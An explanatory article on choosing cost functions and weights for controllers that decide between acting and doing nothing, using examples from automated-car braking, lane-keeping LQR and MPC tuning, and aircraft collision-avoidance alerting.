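# Designing cost functions and reward weights for controllers that must choose between acting and doing nothing

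## What a cost function tells a controller

A cost function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each step toward it, so that a machine can choose the option with the lowest total. Engineers write cost functions for *controllers*, systems that repeatedly observe a situation and choose an action, such as collision alarms, automated cars and, more recently, software agents. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, researchers usually reverse the sign and call the result a reward function, which training tries to maximize. Either way, the designer has to put very different outcomes on one scale, including the harm a controller does by acting and the harm it allows by not acting.

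A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when its sensors detect a pale shape on the road 25 metres ahead. The shape may be a plastic bag or a pedestrian, and the car can brake or drive on. The speed and distance come from an example in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), where a car approaches people on a pavement and can brake at 4.5 m/s². At that deceleration, stopping from 15 m/s takes exactly 25 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so the car can stop in time only if it brakes immediately.

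The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the speed, the distance and, because the car cannot identify the shape, the probability that it is a person. The *actions* are braking, driving on and anything in between. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

For a moving car, doing nothing means driving on, so stopping is an intervention, and it can do harm. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes workplace-injury records that TechCrunch examined. In them, a contractor supplying test drivers to the robotaxi company Waymo reported 11 injuries from 2025, largely from aggressive braking, and one driver could not work for more than 150 days. Drivers at Zoox, a competitor, described abrupt stops for nonexistent debris. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and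 that the injuries were few for the miles driven.

A designer must specify what the car should do, because physics alone does not settle it. The designer builds the cost function from *terms*, each measuring one thing (collisions, harsh braking, delay), and multiplies each term by a *weight* that sets how much it counts relative to the others. If hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 1,000 and a firm stop a weight of 1, the designer accepts up to a thousand firm stops to prevent one such collision. These weights are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the collision weight is much too low. In feedback control, the terms are often squared deviations from a target.

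The word "cost" can mean the cost of one time step or of a whole trip. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, keep the levels apart. Each step has its own reward, a trip's score is the sum over its steps, and a policy's score is the average over the trips it might produce, each counted by its probability. With costs in place of rewards:

G(trip) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T  and  J(policy) = E[G(trip)]

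J is the policy's *expected cost*, and an optimal policy minimizes it. Designers mostly write the per-step cost, although they nearly always care about the whole trajectory.

### Cost now plus expected cost later

The standard mathematical model for these problems is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a cost for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. When the controller cannot observe the true state, it uses its probabilities for the possible states instead.

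The *cost-to-go* V(s) is the lowest expected cost obtainable from state s until the end. It obeys a recursion:

V(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′. For each action, the controller adds the immediate cost to the expected future cost, then chooses the action with the lowest total.

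*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how this recursion generates the logic of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The cost function assigns a large cost to near mid-air collisions and a small cost to advisories. The computation starts at the moment of potential collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards. The expected cost of "climb" is the cost of alerting plus the average cost of the states that may follow, weighted by their likelihood. Repeating this calculation for every action at each earlier time step fills a table of up to 10 million states in about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

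Not alerting is one of the options in that table. It has no alert cost, and any harm it allows is counted in V(s′). It is sometimes the best option even when the danger is acute. In a simplified model that Kochenderfer and colleagues plot, the best action with fewer than five seconds to a potential collision is not to alert. An advisory that comes too late to move the aircraft adds its own cost without reducing the cost-to-go.

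The recursion works the same way for the car. Suppose the shape has a 1% chance of being a pedestrian, and braking now costs 1 and removes the danger. If the car drives on for half a second, 17.5 metres remain and it must brake at 6.4 m/s² to stop. Suppose that emergency stop costs 3 and fails one time in twenty when a pedestrian is there. After another half second, only 10 metres remain. Stopping would then require more than 11 m/s², which is beyond what ordinary tyres can deliver, so the car would hit a pedestrian if one were there.

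Suppose that after the first half second the car is close enough to identify the shape. If it is a bag, the car drives on at no further cost. If it is a person, the car makes the emergency stop, at an expected cost of 3 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 53. Driving on for that half second therefore has an expected cost of 0.01 × 53 = 0.53, less than the 1 for braking, so the car should wait. But if the car still cannot identify the shape after half a second, it faces the same 1% risk with less road. Its lowest-cost option is then the emergency stop, at 3 + 0.01 × 50 = 3.5, and it should have braked at once. The two cases have the same weights and differ only in the model of what the car will learn by waiting, so a designer who judges the weights by behaviour alone can easily mistake a difference in the model for a difference in the weights.

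Real planners also choose responses between the two actions. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) describes a method for cases where a detected vehicle may not exist and no immediate evasive action is necessary. The method weights the costs of two manoeuvres using the probability that the vehicle exists, which produces a smooth reaction without harsh braking.

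Many designers also discount the future, multiplying a cost by a factor a little below 1 for each step of delay. Knox and colleagues found discounting used as an aid to learning in nearly all the driving papers whose reward functions they examined closely, although the usual view is that tasks with a definite end should not be discounted. A discount factor can work as a hidden weight in favour of waiting. At a factor of 0.9 per step, a collision thirty steps away with a cost of 1,000 counts for about 42 now, while the cost of braking now counts in full.

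### What the weights fix and what they leave open

Only the ratios between cost weights affect which action the controller chooses. If every cost in the car example is multiplied by seven, braking costs 7 and driving on towards a clear view costs 3.71, so the car still drives on. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that scaling a reward by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the probabilities of the next states. But if only the collision weight rises, from 1,000 to 3,000, driving on costs 0.01 × (3 + 150) = 1.53 while braking still costs 1, so the car brakes.

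A ratio of weights is meaningful only when the units of the terms are fixed, since measuring delay in minutes instead of seconds changes its effective weight sixtyfold. Any scaling must also apply to every term in the objective. Some learning methods add a bonus for varied behaviour, and scaling the task reward but not the bonus can change the optimum.

A designer who doesn't set costs still chooses them implicitly. Software that labels each part of a camera image usually reports the most likely label. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (2019) shows that this rule amounts to assigning every confusion the same cost, so mistaking a person for road costs no more than mistaking road for a person. If the shape is 99% likely to be a bag, the software reports a bag, and the planner never receives the 1% chance that it is something else.

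Unlike scaling, adding a constant to the cost of every step can change the optimal policy if the controller can end the episode (one run of the task) early. In tasks of fixed length it has no such effect, because every policy's total rises by the same amount. Suppose an obstacle blocks a simulated car for ten steps. Waiting costs 0 per step, while driving into the obstacle costs 5 and ends the episode, so waiting is best. Adding 1 to every step brings the total to 10 for waiting and 6 for crashing immediately, so crashing becomes optimal. If the episode lasted ten steps regardless, the totals would be 10 for waiting and 15 for crashing, and waiting would still be best.

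Published driving rewards have this weakness. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe designs that penalise each elapsed step or a speed of zero. Following Knox and colleagues, they warn that a blocked car may then score better by hitting the obstacle than by standing still. Something similar appears in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), where early termination leads a simulated pendulum to end its episode and so avoid further cost. The usual remedies are a penalty for termination or an "alive bonus" for each step the episode continues, which is a constant per-step penalty with the sign reversed.

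Learning a reward from people's choices can also add an unnoticed constant to it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a case in which the choices don't determine the constant, so it is arbitrary whether the learned reward makes ending the task attractive. One solution is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever at zero reward, which gives the learned rewards a fixed reference point.

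### Adding terms and multiplying them

Most of the driving rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed are sums of terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, many without weights. In a sum, a good score on one term can make up for a bad score on another. If scores range from 0 to 1, with higher being better, a plan with safety 0 and progress 1 gets 0.5 from an equally weighted sum and 0 from a product.

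| Plan | Safety | Progress | Equal sum | Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trip that ends in a collision | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Car stays parked | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Slow trip with a little risk | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

The product suits goals that require several conditions to hold at once. Knox and colleagues give the example of counting a trip as a success only if the car reaches its destination without a collision, and they doubt that a linear sum suits such a goal. But the product gives the parked car and the crashed car the same score, which matters a good deal for a controller that may do nothing. The weighted sum separates them but rates the parked car above a reasonable trip, which the designer can correct by changing the weights. In a product, multiplying one factor by a constant rescales every plan's score equally and leaves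 the ranking unchanged, so a designer who wants safety to count for more has to raise the safety factor to a power.

Sums also fit the recursion, which requires a trip cost that splits into steps. A product over the whole trip does not split that way, but the designer can apply it once, at the end, if the state records what the final score depends on, such as whether a collision has happened.

### Why the right numbers are hard to find

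Driving has no ready-made reward function. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car, and each needs a measurement before it can have a weight. When one of these is hard to measure, designers optimise a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Many reward functions use speed or distance travelled as a proxy for progress, but Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car heading away from its destination can earn reward for these too.

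Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents would also disagree on the weights, and Knox and colleagues expect the right balance to vary between regions and even between uses of the same car. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) adds that human drivers change their objectives with the circumstances, so even one person may not have a single true reward to recover.

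When catastrophes are rare, the weight on them is the most important one and the hardest to check. Hackaday's *Fatalities vs False Positives* (2018) describes a trade-off between everyday ride quality and very infrequent but far worse missed hazards. Suppose a policy makes one firm stop every ten trips and hits a pedestrian once in a million. If a stop has a weight of 1 and a collision has a weight of 1,000, stops add 0.1 to the average cost of a trip and collisions add 0.001. A test of ten thousand trips would almost certainly contain no collision, so its average cost would be the same if the collision weight were 100,000.

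Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a cost function fits stakeholders' interests. They propose eight sanity checks, which can expose some errors but cannot show that none remain. In their experience, designers commonly train a policy, watch it, and ask whether the reward could have caused any behaviour they dislike. This is a weak test because a faulty model of the world or a poor optimiser can produce the same behaviour.

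The plastic bag example comes from a dispute of this kind. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Techdirt's *Report Suggests Rampant Negligence In Uber Self Driving Car Fatality* quoted anonymous claims that engineers had tuned the software too far towards ignoring harmless objects, such as a bag floating over the road. *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* disputes this, citing the federal accident investigators' report that the software had misclassified the pedestrian as something that posed no problem, such as a vehicle or bicycle in another lane. If the tuning was at fault, the remedy is to change how the designers traded false alarms against misses. If the software misclassified the pedestrian, a heavier weight on hitting pedestrians would do little, because the planner's state had no pedestrian in the car's path.

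## Choosing weights in feedback and predictive control

In the simplest feedback control problems, a formula gives the controller's behaviour directly from the weights. The controller has to hold a system near a target, such as a car near the centre of its lane or a pole upright in a robot's hand. In the cost function, one group of weights sets the penalty for distance from the target, and so for letting errors persist, while another sets the penalty for the effort of correcting them.

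### The linear quadratic regulator

The *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR, solves this problem for systems with linear dynamics. A vector x holds the deviations from the target, and a vector u holds the controller's inputs. The dynamics and the cost, summed from now into the indefinite future, are:

ẋ = Ax + Bu  and  J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The matrix A describes how deviations evolve if the controller does nothing, and B describes how the inputs change them. Q and R contain the weights. Most designers make both matrices diagonal, so xᵀQx is q₁x₁² + q₂x₂² + …, with one weight for each squared deviation. R likewise has one weight for each squared input.

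The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) give the solution, in which the best input is proportional to the deviation:

u = −Kx  with  K = R⁻¹BᵀP

The matrix P solves the *algebraic Riccati equation*:

AᵀP + PA + Q − PBR⁻¹BᵀP = 0

P defines the cost-to-go xᵀPx, the lowest remaining cost from state x. The first two terms of the equation give the rate at which that cost would change with no input. Q gives the running cost of being off target, and the last term gives how much the best input reduces the total, after subtracting the input's own cost. These terms sum to zero along the best path.

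Keeping a car centred in its lane is a simple example. If y is the offset from the lane centre and the input u is the rate at which the offset changes, then ẏ = u. With a weight q on the squared offset and r on the squared input, the Riccati equation becomes q − p²/r = 0. Its solution is p = √(qr), and the gain is p/r = √(q/r).

Hespanha, in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control*, proves the general result by completing the square. For the car, as long as the offset eventually dies out, his argument gives:

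∫ (qy² + ru²) dt = p·y(0)² + ∫ r(u + (p/r)y)² dt

The first term on the right depends only on where the car starts, so the input cannot change it. The second term is never negative, and it is zero exactly when u = −(p/r)y. Researchers also run the calculation in reverse to recover weights from a controller they observe.

Digital controllers act in discrete steps, and the state x at the next step is Ax + Bu. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) gives the corresponding gain, (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA, where P solves the discrete-time Riccati equation.

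In the car example, the regulator does nothing only when the car is exactly on target. The penalty on inputs is quadratic, so an input a tenth of the size incurs a hundredth of the penalty, and very small corrections are barely penalized. This suits a system that steers continuously, but not an alarm, where even the mildest intervention should carry more than a negligible penalty.

### Bryson's rule

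The formula still needs numbers for Q and R. *Bryson's rule* sets each weight to one over the square of the largest acceptable value of its variable. Hespanha points out that each term then equals 1 when its variable reaches that value, and that this scaling matters most when the variables have very different units.

Suppose the designer of the lane-keeping car accepts at most 0.5 m of offset and 0.5 m/s of sideways motion. Then q = 1/0.5² = 4 and r = 4, and the gain is √(4/4) = 1 per second. An offset at its limit of 0.5 m calls for exactly the largest acceptable input, 0.5 m/s. If the designer then quadruples q, the gain only doubles:

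| Car starting 0.5 m off centre | q = 4, r = 4 | q = 16, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 per second | 2 per second |
| Input at the start | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Offset after one second | 0.18 m | 0.07 m |
| Squared offset, summed over time | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Squared input, summed over time | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Quadrupling q is equivalent to setting the maximum acceptable offset in Bryson's rule to 0.25 m. The new controller commands the full 0.5 m/s at an offset of 0.25 m and twice that limit at 0.5 m. The LQR doesn't enforce the limits because they entered the calculation only as weights.

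The rule's inverse squares are only starting weights. In *Optimization-Based Control*, Murray (2010) attributes to Bryson and Ho a procedure that then adjusts them, by trial and error if necessary, to balance response time, damping and effort. His example is an aircraft that hovers on vectored thrust. He treats a 1 cm sideways error as equal to a 10 cm height error, which makes the sideways weight 100 times larger. The aircraft moves sideways much faster than with equal weights, but it oscillates slightly and needs quite large inputs. Hespanha likewise says that the rule usually gives good results but is often only the start of trial and error.

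Choosing weights is difficult partly because their effect on behaviour depends on the dynamics. If the car's input is its sideways acceleration, the system is a double integrator, a problem Murray also solves. The speed of response then grows with the fourth root of the offset weight, so responding twice as fast requires a weight 16 times larger. The damping ratio, which measures how strongly the system suppresses oscillation, stays at 0.707 whatever the offset weight, and the car overshoots the centre by about 4%. Adding a weight on sideways speed reduces the overshoot, but some of it returns if the designer later raises the offset weight to get a quicker response.

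Relating the response a designer wants to the LQR cost is sometimes difficult, according to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Their example is a Boeing 747 at cruise, which has a poorly damped oscillation in yaw and roll called the Dutch roll. An autopilot that resisted all yawing would also resist steady turns, so the cost applies to a filtered yaw rate that fades when the turn is steady. The LQR raises the damping to about 40% of the level at which the oscillation would vanish, compared with about 30% for simple feedback from the same signal to the rudder. That improvement may not justify the more complex controller.

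Some systems have a natural common unit for the cost, such as energy. *FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems* (Mlynář, Berndorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for tiny oscillators such as levitated particles, usually used to remove mechanical energy from them. The software weights each position and velocity by the energy it represents, so the state weights follow from the physical model. The user must still choose the input weights, and larger values give gentler control.

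### Planning ahead within limits

*Model predictive control*, or MPC, handles limits that the LQR ignores. At each step it solves a planning problem over the next N steps, the *horizon*:

minimize ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_N−1, u_N−1) + V(x_N)

The plan must satisfy the dynamics model and any limits on states and inputs. The stage cost ℓ is often the same quadratic as in the LQR, and the *terminal cost* V represents the cost incurred after the horizon. The controller applies only the first input of the plan, measures the new state and plans again.

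Without a terminal cost, a short horizon favours doing nothing. Suppose the lane-keeping car plans a single step of 0.1 seconds with q = r = 4. The stage cost penalises the input and the present offset, which no input can change, so the optimal input is zero however far off centre the car is. Adding the regulator's own cost-to-go, 4y², as the terminal cost changes the optimal input to u = −0.91y, close to the LQR's −y.

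*A Model Predictive Control Approach for Quadrotor Cruise Control* (Chen and Kehler, 2025) applies this remedy to a simulated four-rotor drone that plans ten steps, or one second, ahead. The cost weights altitude at 100 and the other positions and the angles at 10. The terminal cost comes from the Riccati equation, so the controller behaves just like an LQR near the target. *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning* (Bøhn, Gros and colleagues, 2021) notes that a more accurate terminal cost permits a shorter horizon, which saves computation.

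If a gust pushes the drone outside a permitted region, there may be no plan that satisfies every constraint, and the controller then has nothing to apply. Designers therefore soften constraints with *slack variables*, which measure the size of a violation, and add a penalty for them to the cost. *TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of ½γξ² for a violation ξ.

A penalty proportional to the violation enforces a constraint exactly if its weight is large enough. Suppose roadworks require the car to stay at least 0.5 m to the left of its lane centre, and consider only the position y where it settles, measured leftwards from the centre in metres. The cost 4y² favours the centre. With a penalty of s per metre of shortfall, the total is 4y² + s(0.5 − y), and the best position is s/8, up to 0.5 m. At s = 3 the car settles 12.5 cm short, and from s = 4 upwards it meets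 the constraint exactly. This threshold is the slope of 4y² at 0.5 m, the rate at which the cost would fall if the car moved slightly back towards the centre, and it equals the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

A squared penalty has no such threshold. With ½γξ², the shortfall is 4/(8 + γ) metres, which is 3.7 cm at γ = 100 and 4 mm at γ = 1,000 but never zero. Small violations add very little to the objective, just as small inputs do in the LQR. In a full MPC problem the marginal saving also varies with the state. To guarantee that the constraint holds in every state where some plan can satisfy it, the designer needs a linear penalty larger than the biggest marginal saving across those states.

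### Wanting one thing and weighting another

So far, the designer has used the weights both to express what they want and to compute the gain. One set of weights can serve both purposes if the model of the system is perfect. For imperfect models, Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016) use two sets in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*. The *performance weights* stay fixed and define the cost that the designer measures on the real system. The *design weights* go into the Riccati equation, and the designer adjusts them until the measured cost is low.

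The lane-keeping car shows why design weights and performance weights can differ. Suppose the lane runs along the crown of a steeply cambered road, so an uncorrected offset y grows at a rate of 0.75y per second, but the designer's model omits this effect. With the performance weights still at q = r = 4, the faulty model gives a gain of 1. Starting from 0.5 m, the real car then accumulates a cost of 4, while the model predicts 1. The best gain for the real road is 2, which reduces the actual cost to 2. To get that gain from the faulty model, the designer has to raise the design weight on the offset from 4 to 16. The increase makes up for the missing camber and doesn't reflect a change in how much the designer cares about the offset.

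Marco and colleagues prefer to adjust the weights, although adjusting the gains directly would also work. Every gain from an LQR calculation stabilises at least the nominal model, and there are usually fewer weights to search than entries in the gain matrix. Fisher and Annaswamy instead keep the original weights and have the controller learn the dynamics while it operates.

### Searching for weights by experiment

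The robot in the study by Marco and colleagues balances a pole, hinged to a handle, by accelerating its hand. Its performance cost has weights of 1 on the pole's angle, 100 on its angular velocity, 10 on the hand's position, 200 on the hand's velocity and 10 on the hand's acceleration. The velocity weights are high because the researchers wanted quiet motion. They tuned the design weights with *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one. It went as follows:

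1. The researchers chose two design weights to vary, those on the two velocities, and allowed each to range from 0.5 to 500. The search began with the performance weights, 100 and 200.
2. They ran five starting trials, one with those initial weights and one at each corner of the permitted range. A trial lasted two minutes, and they discarded the first 30 seconds before averaging the cost. If the robot broke a safety limit, they stopped the trial and recorded a fixed cost of 3.0.
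3. The program fitted a *Gaussian process* to the results. For every untried pair of weights, this model gives a predicted cost and an uncertainty, which is small near pairs the robot has already tried.
4. From the fitted model, the program calculated how likely each pair was to be the best. It then selected the trial that it expected to reveal most about where the minimum lies, even if that trial itself was likely to go badly. This selection rule is called Entropy Search.
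5. The program computed the LQR gain for the selected weights, the robot ran the trial, and the result went into the model. After 20 rounds the program returned the pair most likely to be the best.

Over five new trials, the average cost was 0.76, which was 31.9% lower than the initial controller's 1.12. The initial controller already used the best linear model the researchers had.

They then fitted a pole of twice the length and kept the model of the short one.

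| Experiment | Search trials | Initial cost | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pole, two weights | 20 | 1.12 | 0.76 |
| Long pole, two weights | 20 | unstable | 0.059 |
| Long pole, four weights | 46 | unstable | 0.040 |

The best weights depended heavily on the pole. For the short pole, they were 0.5 on the pole's angular velocity and 140 on the hand's velocity. For the long pole, they were about 163 and 0.5, nearly the reverse, although the goal was the same. Some of that reversal may come from the wrong model rather than the longer pole, because both changed together. In each case, one weight ended at the bottom of its permitted range, so a wider range might have given a better result.

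Marco and colleagues say that manual tuning or a grid search could probably have handled two weights, but that four are already difficult for a person to tune. They did not run a competing method on the robot. Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have set their alert costs using a related search with a fitted surrogate model.

### Recent results on vehicles and aircraft

Bravo-Palacios and colleagues tuned the parameters of an MPC racing controller on a full-size Lexus LC500. Their solver runs many planning problems in parallel on a graphics processor, which lets Bayesian optimisation test settings in batches. The car drove significantly faster with these settings than with a hand-tuned baseline. In *AERO-LQG*, Engelsman and Klein (2025) searched for controller weights for small aircraft with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the better candidates. They report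 gains of several tens of percent on a linear model of a hovering quadrotor and observe that no analytical guidance exists for choosing the weights.

Such percentages depend on the starting point as well as on the tuner. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) compares four types of controller in simulation, with the same tuning budget for each. Each controller gets twelve candidate settings, including its original one, scored on two development flights. The best three are then tested on a separate validation flight to select the winner. The original settings had not been individually tuned, so, according to the study, the measured gains also reflect how good each baseline was. The same caution applies to the hand-tuned Lexus.

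Settings that work well for one task may not work well for another. *TACO* (2025) used Bayesian optimisation in simulation to tune a quadrotor's gains separately for four paths of similar shape flown at increasing speeds. The gains tuned for each path performed best on that path. The paper proposes re-optimising the gains at regular intervals during flight, using a model that predicts performance from the gains, the path ahead and the current state. For ground vehicles, *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) reviews controllers whose weights change with speed, road curvature and friction. One of these controllers, which sets its weights with a neural network, tracked its path more accurately in simulation.

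*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the instructions for a language model that turns a passenger's request into whole-number weights from 0 to 10 for an automated car's MPC. The language model must explain its changes in simple terms without mentioning weights or costs. Because no non-zero weight can be more than ten times another, a larger ratio, such as treating one collision as equal to a thousand firm stops, has to come from how the designers scaled the cost terms beforehand, which the passenger cannot influence.

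### Where tuning fails

Because weights interact, tuning them one at a time can miss the best combination, but a joint search gets harder with each added weight. *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares two ways of searching over the many weights of a robot's controller. After 200 iterations, ordinary Bayesian optimisation reduced the cost from 2.677 to 0.703, while a variant that assumes only a few of the weights matter much reached 0.23. Bøhn and colleagues tuned the horizon of a simulated pendulum controller together with the rule for when to recompute its plan. Joint tuning cut computation time by 36% and improved control by 18.4% over the best standard MPC, and it produced improvements that tuning the same parameters separately did not.

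Noise is a second difficulty, because the lowest cost in a long series of noisy trials is partly due to luck. *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025) describes tuning four coupled gains on a real vehicle, where the best result came on the 31st trial and measurement noise was considerable. It is sensible to rerun the best setting several times, as Marco and colleagues did. They also had to tune their method itself, restarting the search twice in the four-weight experiment to adjust the statistical model and the fixed cost assigned to an unstable trial.

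The most serious failure comes from minimizing a badly chosen cost, and better search makes it worse. A tuner minimizes the measured cost, which includes performance weights that somebody chose by judgement. If the designer of the lane-keeping car measured only the squared offset, every increase in the gain would improve the score, and the search would stop only at the edge of its permitted range. Bøhn and colleagues similarly suspect that the problem itself is badly posed when learning settles on an unstable controller.

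The fixed cost of 3.0 for an unstable trial also determines how heavily failure is penalized. Marco and colleagues set such values slightly above the cost of a poor but stable controller, not according to the harm a fall would do. That is reasonable for a robot that can stop safely at its limits, and they state that they assume failures are acceptable during the search. On a road vehicle, the same choice would make the tuner treat losing control as only a little worse than driving badly.

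## Pricing an intervention against doing nothing

Unlike the regulator's quadratic penalty, the cost function of an alarm has to charge for every alert, however mild. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, do this for TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Large airliners carry TCAS, which gives pilots the same kind of advice as ACAS X but follows rules that engineers wrote by hand over several decades. The 2010 study computes rules from a cost function with two terms:

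cost of an encounter = C + λA

The cost of an encounter is C + λA, where C is 1 if the encounter ends in a *conflict* and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the system alerts and 0 otherwise. A conflict here is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The weight λ is the cost of an alert relative to a conflict. The average cost over all encounters is the probability of a conflict plus λ times the probability of an alert.

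### When an alert is worth its price

Suppose the system has a single chance to alert. Let p₀ be the probability of a conflict if it stays silent and p₁ the probability if it alerts. Silence has an expected cost of p₀, and an alert has an expected cost of p₁ + λ. The alert is therefore the better choice when

p₀ − p₁ > λ

Suppose p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.004, so that an alert lowers the probability of a conflict by 0.016. At λ = 0.01, the expected cost is 0.014 with an alert and 0.02 without one, so the system should alert. At λ = 0.02, the expected cost of alerting rises to 0.024, so the system should stay silent. On average, 62.5 such alerts prevent one conflict. A designer who sets λ to 0.01 accepts up to 100 alerts per conflict prevented, and raising λ to 0.02 lowers that limit to 50.

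By this rule, at λ = 0.01 the system should not alert if the alert comes so late that it only lowers the probability of a conflict from 0.9 to 0.895. Some designers would find that hard to defend, and a small change to the cost function reverses it. Kochenderfer and colleagues mention a version by Winder and Kuchar in which every encounter with a collision costs the same, whether or not the system alerted, so an alert adds λ only if the encounter ends safely. The expected cost of the late alert is then 0.895 + 0.105 × 0.01, or about 0.896. This is less than the 0.9 for not alerting, so the system should alert. In the first example, the costs under the two versions differ by only 0.00004.

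Designers can also penalize the disruption an alert causes instead of the alert itself. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues balance collisions against deviation from the flight plan. This suits an unmanned aircraft that carries out the manoeuvre itself. For TCAS, Kochenderfer and colleagues keep the penalty on each alert, partly because the system does not know the flight plan and partly because reducing false alerts will also reduce deviations.

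### The value of waiting

With more than one chance to alert, p₀ is the wrong figure for silence, because a system that stays silent now can still alert later. Kochenderfer and colleagues give a two-step example. An alert now leaves a probability γ of a conflict, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the system stays silent, it gets one more chance. An alert at that point is certain to prevent the conflict, and silence is certain to lead to one. Something like this could happen if the other aircraft is about to climb or descend and the system will see which a second later. With γ = 0.3 and λ = 0.01, the options are:

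| Plan | Probability of conflict | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Wait one step, then alert | 0 | 0.01 |
| Never alert | 1 | 1 |

Many proposed systems alert when the probability that a conflict will occur without an alert passes a fixed threshold. Here that probability is 1 at both steps, so such a system alerts either immediately or never, and no threshold makes it wait one step.

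A rule that Lincoln Laboratory researchers proposed in the late 1980s is designed to delay alerting as long as some alert would still bring the probability of a conflict below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, it correctly waits at the first step. But it also waits at the second, where an alert would bring the probability to zero, and so it misses the last chance to escape.

The cost-to-go recursion avoids both errors because its expected cost for doing nothing accounts for the best use of later chances to act. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, gives an example from a simulated encounter in which a conflict costs 1 and a first alert costs 0.01. Nineteen seconds in, the expected cost was 0.044 for advising a descent, 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for advising a climb. The descent figure includes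 the 0.01 for the alert, so the advisory reduced the remaining expected cost from 0.046 to about 0.034, which exceeded the cost of the alert by 0.002.

Waiting is worth less when the response to an alert is slow or uncertain. In monitoring data from the Boston area that Kochenderfer and colleagues quote, only 13% of pilots' responses were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes, and 24% went in the opposite direction. The researchers expect an optimal system to alert earlier if it accounts for such responses.

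How much planning ahead helps in practice depends on how well the plan is computed. Kochenderfer and colleagues tested three threshold rules on a simplified problem, and in places these did better than the optimised logic, which should have been optimal but used a coarse grid of states. In the least noisy setting, the optimised logic's conflict rate never fell below 0.006, while the threshold rules could reach zero if they alerted often enough.

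### Six possible outcomes

An alert is *necessary* if the encounter would have ended in a conflict without it. Nobody can observe that on a real flight, but a simulation can run the same encounter with and without the system. Both runs use the same random seed, which fixes the random movements of the aircraft. The runs are identical until the pilot responds to an alert, so the alert caused any later difference.

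Comparing the two runs gives six possible outcomes. Kochenderfer and colleagues simulated 500,000 close encounters with TCAS and with a logic optimised at λ = 0.1. The last two columns convert their results to counts per 100,000 encounters.

| Outcome | Conflict without the system | Alert | Conflict with the system | TCAS | Optimised logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection | no | no | no | 48,900 | 86,900 |
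| False alarm | no | yes | no | 50,800 | 12,800 |
| Induced conflict | no | yes | yes | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Correct detection | yes | yes | no | 293 | 288 |
| Late alert | yes | yes | yes | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Missed detection | yes | no | yes | 0 | 6.3 |

Unnecessary alerts (false alarms and induced conflicts) made up more than 99% of the alerts from TCAS and about 98% of those from the optimised logic. TCAS alerts so often partly because it is designed to keep a vertical separation well above 100 feet, but the share is high mainly because conflicts are rare. Without any system, only about one close encounter in 321 ended in a conflict. Collisions are far rarer. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet transport aircraft at one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours.

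A high share of unnecessary alerts doesn't by itself show that λ is too low. In the earlier example, an alert was worth issuing at λ = 0.01 even though it prevented a conflict only 1.6% of the time.

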